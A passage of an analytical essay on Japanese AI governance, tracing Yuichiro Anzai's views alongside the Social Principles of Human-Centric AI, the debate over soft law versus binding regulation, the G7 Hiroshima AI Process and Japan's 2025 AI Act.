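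The economic defence is the better of the two. Krikke answers the fear that machines will set their own goals, but the critics are worried about companies and governments. A council of research managers, university presidents and business representatives, rather than "society", wrote the roadmap's goals. Higher productivity makes better care affordable, but it doesn't ensure that anyone pays for it.

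Anzai partly agreed with the critics about the problem. The last of his October 2017 slides refers to the social instability that results from combining information technology with capitalism, and presents Society 5.0 as what would follow once Japan had overcome that instability. The slide does not explain how Japan would do so.

### Japan's position today

Anzai was right about where the American companies' advantage lay. In late 2026 the strongest general AI models come from the United States, and the best models that anyone can download come from China. No Japanese company is among the leaders in either group.

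His advice to build AI into finely made products is harder to judge. General models have made the advice easier to follow, because a manufacturer can now rent a capable model instead of developing one. A Japanese robot or medical scanner could therefore succeed without a leading Japanese model. Its manufacturer would then depend on a foreign supplier for price and access, much as it already does for chips. The test of the strategy is whether AI has raised the sales and productivity of Japan's manufacturers, which rankings of language models don't measure.

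## Principles, law and international coordination

Anzai said little about how governments should regulate AI, and most of what he did say dates from the 2017 roundtable. The Japanese government has since produced principles, guidelines and a law, some of them through councils he chaired, so readers could easily attribute to him positions he is not known to have taken.

### What he said about rules

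In a conversation he published with colleagues, Anzai called for early debate on ethics and law because AI is hard to predict and may one day form autonomous networks. He did not say what the rules should contain, who should write them, or whether breaking them should carry a penalty.

When Anzai mentioned particular laws, such as the amended privacy act, he treated them mostly as helpful to the technology. Yamanishi more bluntly listed the legal system as one of the "five walls" that Keidanren wanted to break through; the others were ministries, technology, skilled people and public acceptance.

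Anzai could consistently want one law that opens up hospital data and another that restrains unpredictable machines. But the two aims conflict when a hospital wants to use patients' data in a system whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, and he did not say which should take priority.

There is no known statement in which Anzai prefers soft law to hard regulation, though he may have made one in a speech or book that is harder to find. At the roundtable, Yamanishi came closest to expressing that preference, saying that industry wanted to draw up guidelines to help people understand and accept the new technology, whereas Anzai's own example was a binding act.

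The government's preference is well documented. In the same month as the roundtable, the communications ministry's expert conference published draft guidelines for AI research and warned that it was "NOT appropriate" (capitals in the original) to treat them as a step towards regulation.

### Who wrote the Social Principles

*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), by James Wright, traces the country's official work on AI ethics to a dispute over a magazine cover. Wright interviewed three members of the committees involved. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence had illustrated its journal with a humanoid maid holding a broom, which drew public criticism. Arisa Ema, a researcher on technology and society, then persuaded the society to set up an ethics committee. Its 2017 guidelines did not mention sexism, but they did require AI itself to follow them if it was to become a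 member of society.

Several of the same experts then worked on the communications ministry's guidelines, and some later joined the council that drafted the Social Principles. According to Wright, the Social Principles essentially merged the ministry's two sets of guidelines.

Osamu Sudoh, then a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the drafting council, and Hiroaki Kitano was vice-chair. Sudoh's slides *先進的生成AIシステムとAI人材育成* (2025) also list him as chair of the ministry's conference, which helps explain the overlap. The appendix to the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* lists 25 members in all, and Anzai is not one of them.

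A review council under Anzai's Strategic Council held the first discussions. In February 2019 the "AI Strategy Expert Meeting" set up Sudoh's council to finish the work and propose a text to the ministers. The Meeting was very probably his AI Strategy Implementation Council under an English name, although the appendix does not name its chair. Anzai therefore oversaw the process for at least part of the time, but there is no evidence that he wrote any of the text.

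Sudoh's council was also broader than Anzai's original one. It included lawyers, a representative of the Japan Medical Association, the head of a study group on technology for the elderly, and managers from Toyota, Hitachi, NEC and other companies.

### Three values and seven principles

The three values are dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Dignity means that Japan should not build a society where people depend too much on AI, or where someone uses AI to control their behaviour in an excessive pursuit of efficiency. People should use AI "as a tool" to develop their abilities and do more creative work. Diversity and inclusion means that people of different backgrounds can each pursue their own well-being, and sustainability covers climate change and social disparities.

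The seven principles apply these values:

- Human-centric: AI must not infringe the rights guaranteed by the constitution and international standards, and people must decide for themselves how to use it.
- Education and literacy: everyone should be able to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science, including working adults and the elderly.
- Privacy: people should have a substantial part in managing their own data, with more protection for sensitive matters such as medical history.
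- Security: society should weigh benefits against risks and avoid relying on one or a few types of AI.
- Fair competition: no country or company should use a dominant position to collect data unfairly, and AI should not concentrate wealth and influence.
- Fairness, accountability and transparency: people should get suitable explanations, including when AI is in use and where its data came from.
- Innovation: data should be usable across borders, and the government must reform regulations that stand in the way.

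The last principle treats deregulation as part of AI ethics. *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the aim is to realise the three values through AI, not to restrict AI in order to protect them. The principles also define AI broadly, as "highly complex information systems in general". That definition would be far too wide for a law with penalties but does little harm in a non-binding text.

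The Social Principles overlap with some of Anzai's concerns. He had wanted people to be able to trust that anonymised data was safe, and the privacy principle has a similar purpose. At the roundtable he also praised the aim of a diverse and flexible society in the government's Fifth Basic Plan. He did not speak of human dignity there, and Habu, rather than Anzai, raised the issue of dependence. Habu doubted that society could rely completely on systems that fail to recognise anything new, but he expected infrastructure, energy and food supply to come to depend on AI as a matter of course. The principles do not specify when such dependence becomes excessive.

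### How a non-binding text was meant to work

The council addressed the seven principles to society as a whole, especially legislators and ministries, which were to build them into policy. Developers and companies were to write more detailed principles of their own and comply with them. Users were to learn enough about AI to judge its proposals for themselves. The council also wanted countries to agree on and share non-binding principles for developers.

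The Social Principles had some effect inside the government, where ministries could turn a general aim into more specific documents. According to a CSIS timeline (2025), the communications ministry issued guidelines on using AI in August 2019, and the industry ministry published a report on AI governance in July 2021. Guidelines for businesses followed in April 2024.

Their effect on companies is harder to trace. The text makes the "appropriate stakeholders" responsible for the consequences of AI, "depending on the nature of the problem". A patient harmed by a faulty diagnosis could not tell from this wording whether to hold the hospital or the software company responsible, and would have to rely on existing law.

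### The dispute over soft law

The government's main argument is that technology changes faster than law. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications cites the delay between writing a law and enforcing it, and the risk that detailed duties will inhibit innovation. It adds that AI could help with Japan's shrinking workforce. In CSIS's *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka*, Habuka describes the approach as agile governance that involves many groups, rather than top-down command and control.

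One of Wright's interviewees explained more candidly that the drafters of the ministry's principles chose abstract wording and soft law so that the computer scientists and legal scholars working on them could agree. The computer scientists had argued that people would be unable to control AI in the future, while the legal scholars insisted that they must. This let them finish the document, but it left open the problem that had led Anzai to call for a debate on ethics and law.

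Critics had noticed the vagueness before the government adopted the principles. In Keio University's February 2019 roundtable, *How to Create a Free and Fair Society Amidst AI Networking*, the constitutional lawyer Tatsuhiko Yamamoto praised official talk of a "human-centric" and inclusive society but felt that nobody had worked out the details. He worried about credit scores like those in China, where a low score can make it harder to get a loan, a job or a plane ticket.

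Fumiaki Kobayashi, a ruling-party member of parliament, replied that rules normally come after the technology, as traffic rules came after the car. Yamamoto answered that this could be too late, and gave nuclear weapons as an example. He agreed that legal regulation should come later, but wanted engineers to consider ethics while designing a system.

The machine-learning researcher Hiromi Arai showed how the designers of an AI that selects applicants could limit how much gender affects the result and then look for the best candidates within that limit. She did not think engineers alone should decide on the limit, and a general principle of fairness doesn't determine it either.

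Facial recognition raises a similar difficulty. Mitsuo Wakameda of NEC explained that a camera searching for one person has to record the facial features of everybody who walks past, even if the system promptly deletes the others' data. A company could cite the principles to call this compatible with human dignity because the data is deleted, and a human rights group could cite the same principles to call it a violation because nobody consented. The final text of the Social Principles is more specific than the talk Yamamoto had complained about, but it does not settle such a case.

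Wright goes further and calls the result "ethics-washing" on a national scale, meaning that the principles make the government look responsible without changing much. He argues that they lack practical mechanisms and leave deep inequalities in place. He also cites the researcher Luke Munn, who calls AI principles in general "toothless". His argument gets some support from the AI society's ethics committee, which assured members that its guidelines would not be put into practice immediately and that it had no pressing plan to check research against them.

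Ema, who had sat on Sudoh's council, told the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada in an interview about two scandals in 2019, in the months after the Social Principles appeared. In August, a recruitment company was found to have sold data on students to its client companies. In November, an academic who ran an AI company posted racist remarks about the company's hiring policy and then blamed a machine for them. The Social Principles did not prevent either scandal, and the privacy regulator could act against the recruitment company only because a binding law covered the data.

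Japan never relied on soft law alone, which is the best reply to the critics. In *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (2025), Kyoko Yoshinaga describes voluntary guidelines combined with binding laws for particular sectors. Companies also have commercial reasons to behave well. Wakameda said NEC gave accountability a high priority because it directly affected the business, though he admitted that Japanese companies were often just trying to avoid an online backlash.

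Reputational pressure works best when the public can see what a company is doing. It does little to protect a job applicant who never learns that an AI scored her. A binding duty to tell her would protect her better than a guideline.

Businesses might accept such duties more readily than the government fears. In a working paper for the University of Tokyo, Ogawa (2024) reported that companies in interviews and citizens in a survey widely accepted that rules should become stricter as the risk rises. The European Union's AI Act follows this principle by banning some systems and regulating high-risk ones, though it is easier for companies to accept the principle in an interview than to comply with a particular rule.

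The evidence that soft law has helped innovation is mixed. The World Economic Forum's *Global leadership, local action* (2026) credits voluntary governance with spurring innovation in Japan, while recommending stronger transparency and enforcement. But the Cabinet Office (2026) acknowledged in the AI Basic Plan of July 2026 that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in AI use and private investment. Light rules did not close that gap and stricter ones might have widened it, but shortages of skilled people and computing power probably matter more than how strict the rules are.

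### The UN panel and the symposium

Anzai sat on the UN panel on digital cooperation, chaired by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, the panel's June 2019 report, recommended that autonomous systems be designed so that their decisions can be explained, and that humans remain accountable for their use. The panel also called for audits and certification, and said that life-and-death decisions should not be delegated to machines.

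The call for explanations matches Anzai's observation that a shogi program could not explain its moves. Audits would also help fill the gap in his remarks on anonymised records. However, the panel had about twenty members, and its report is evidence of what they could agree on, much like the documents of his Japanese councils.

His other known international contribution, comments at the second French-German-Japanese symposium on human-centric AI, is harder to trace. Wright's reference list dates the comments to January 2021, but the organisers date the symposium earlier. The Institute for Future Initiatives' *Human-centric Artificial Intelligence* (2020) announces an online event from 16 to 20 November 2020, and the closing statement is dated 20 November. Wright may have made a mistake or listed the date on which he watched a recording.

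The symposium's programme suited Anzai. Senior officials presented their countries' AI strategies, and a panel discussed what "human-centric" meant in practice, according to Kooperation International's *2nd French-German-Japanese Symposium on human-centric Artificial Intelligence concluded with joint final declaration*. The AI Japan R&D Network, which Japanese research institutions had formed a year earlier, co-organised the event.

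No text of Anzai's comments has turned up. The Embassy of France to Japan's *Joint statement of French, German and Japanese participants on AI collaboration* (2020) names no individual speakers, so nothing in it can safely be attributed to him. It calls human-centred AI a shared value of the three countries and proposes to look next at the environment as well as at people and machines.

### From Hiroshima to the AI Act

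Japan wanted to shape international rules from the start. The communications ministry proposed principles for AI research at a G7 meeting in Takamatsu in April 2016. Its later guidelines appeared in English, and Japanese delegates presented them at the OECD, the G7 and the G20.

This work led to the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched as host of the G7 in 2023. The process produced eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, neither of which is binding. The International Bar Association's *G7 Hiroshima Process international guiding principles for developing advanced AI systems* notes that both refer companies to existing international standards on business and human rights, under which a company should investigate how its activities might harm people and give them a way to complain. This guidance is more specific than most of the Social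 Principles, but a company that ignores it faces no penalty under the process.

Japan then passed a law on AI. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer who had been on Sudoh's council, writes in *AI新法を読み解く* (2025) that the government wanted the law because Japan was behind in developing and using AI and the public was increasingly anxious about it. Promoting AI would address the first problem and controlling it the second, and the act deals mainly with promotion.

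The government promulgated the AI Act on 4 June 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. One Asia Lawyers Group (2026), in a newsletter on Japan's AI legislation, counts 28 articles and notes that, in substance, only Article 7 applies to companies. Under that article, companies should try to use AI productively and must cooperate with government measures. The act contains no penalties.

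The law gives the government the new task of analysing cases in which the development or use of AI infringes people's rights and considering what to do, according to slides from the Foreign Press Center Japan (2025). Officials can therefore investigate a harmful system and publish what they find, but they need another law, such as the privacy act, to punish anyone.

The AI Act is binding but has no penalties, so it doesn't fit neatly into either soft law or hard regulation. One Asia Lawyers Group warns companies not to assume they can ignore it. The act provides for guidelines, which the government's AI headquarters adopted in December 2025. The older guidelines for businesses reached version 1.2 in March 2026. Business partners and courts may begin to treat these documents as the normal standard of care, which would give them some force even without fines.

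The Japanese government still uses the term "human-centric". In an English summary of its AI guidelines from February 2026, the Cabinet Office (2026) asks businesses to set up AI governance, be transparent and use technology to ensure safety. It asks citizens to act as responsible users "based on principles of human-centric AI". In 2019 the principles mostly described society's obligations to people, but they now also cover people's own responsibilities.

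The AI Basic Plan of July 2026 commits the government to actively and constantly reviewing the rules, including the AI Act. It discusses AI agents and calls for better control and management of systems that learn and create by themselves. Nine years earlier, Anzai had wanted the legal debate to prepare for a world of autonomous, connected AIs. The government is now addressing that subject, though still mainly through guidelines.

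### Anzai on generative AI and the new law

The only recent source for Anzai's views is a lecture he gave to the Asiatic Society of Japan on 16 June 2025, twelve days after the AI Act was promulgated. The society's speaker biography confirms that he is the same Anzai. The synopsis lists legal systems and ethics among the many things that AI is changing, and says the lecture will offer some ideas on how people can or should live with it. It doesn't mention generative AI or the act.

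No comment by Anzai on the Hiroshima process or the AI Act has turned up. Judging by his earlier remarks, he might welcome the AI Act as a support for industry, as he welcomed the privacy act in 2017, or object that it does too little about unpredictable systems.
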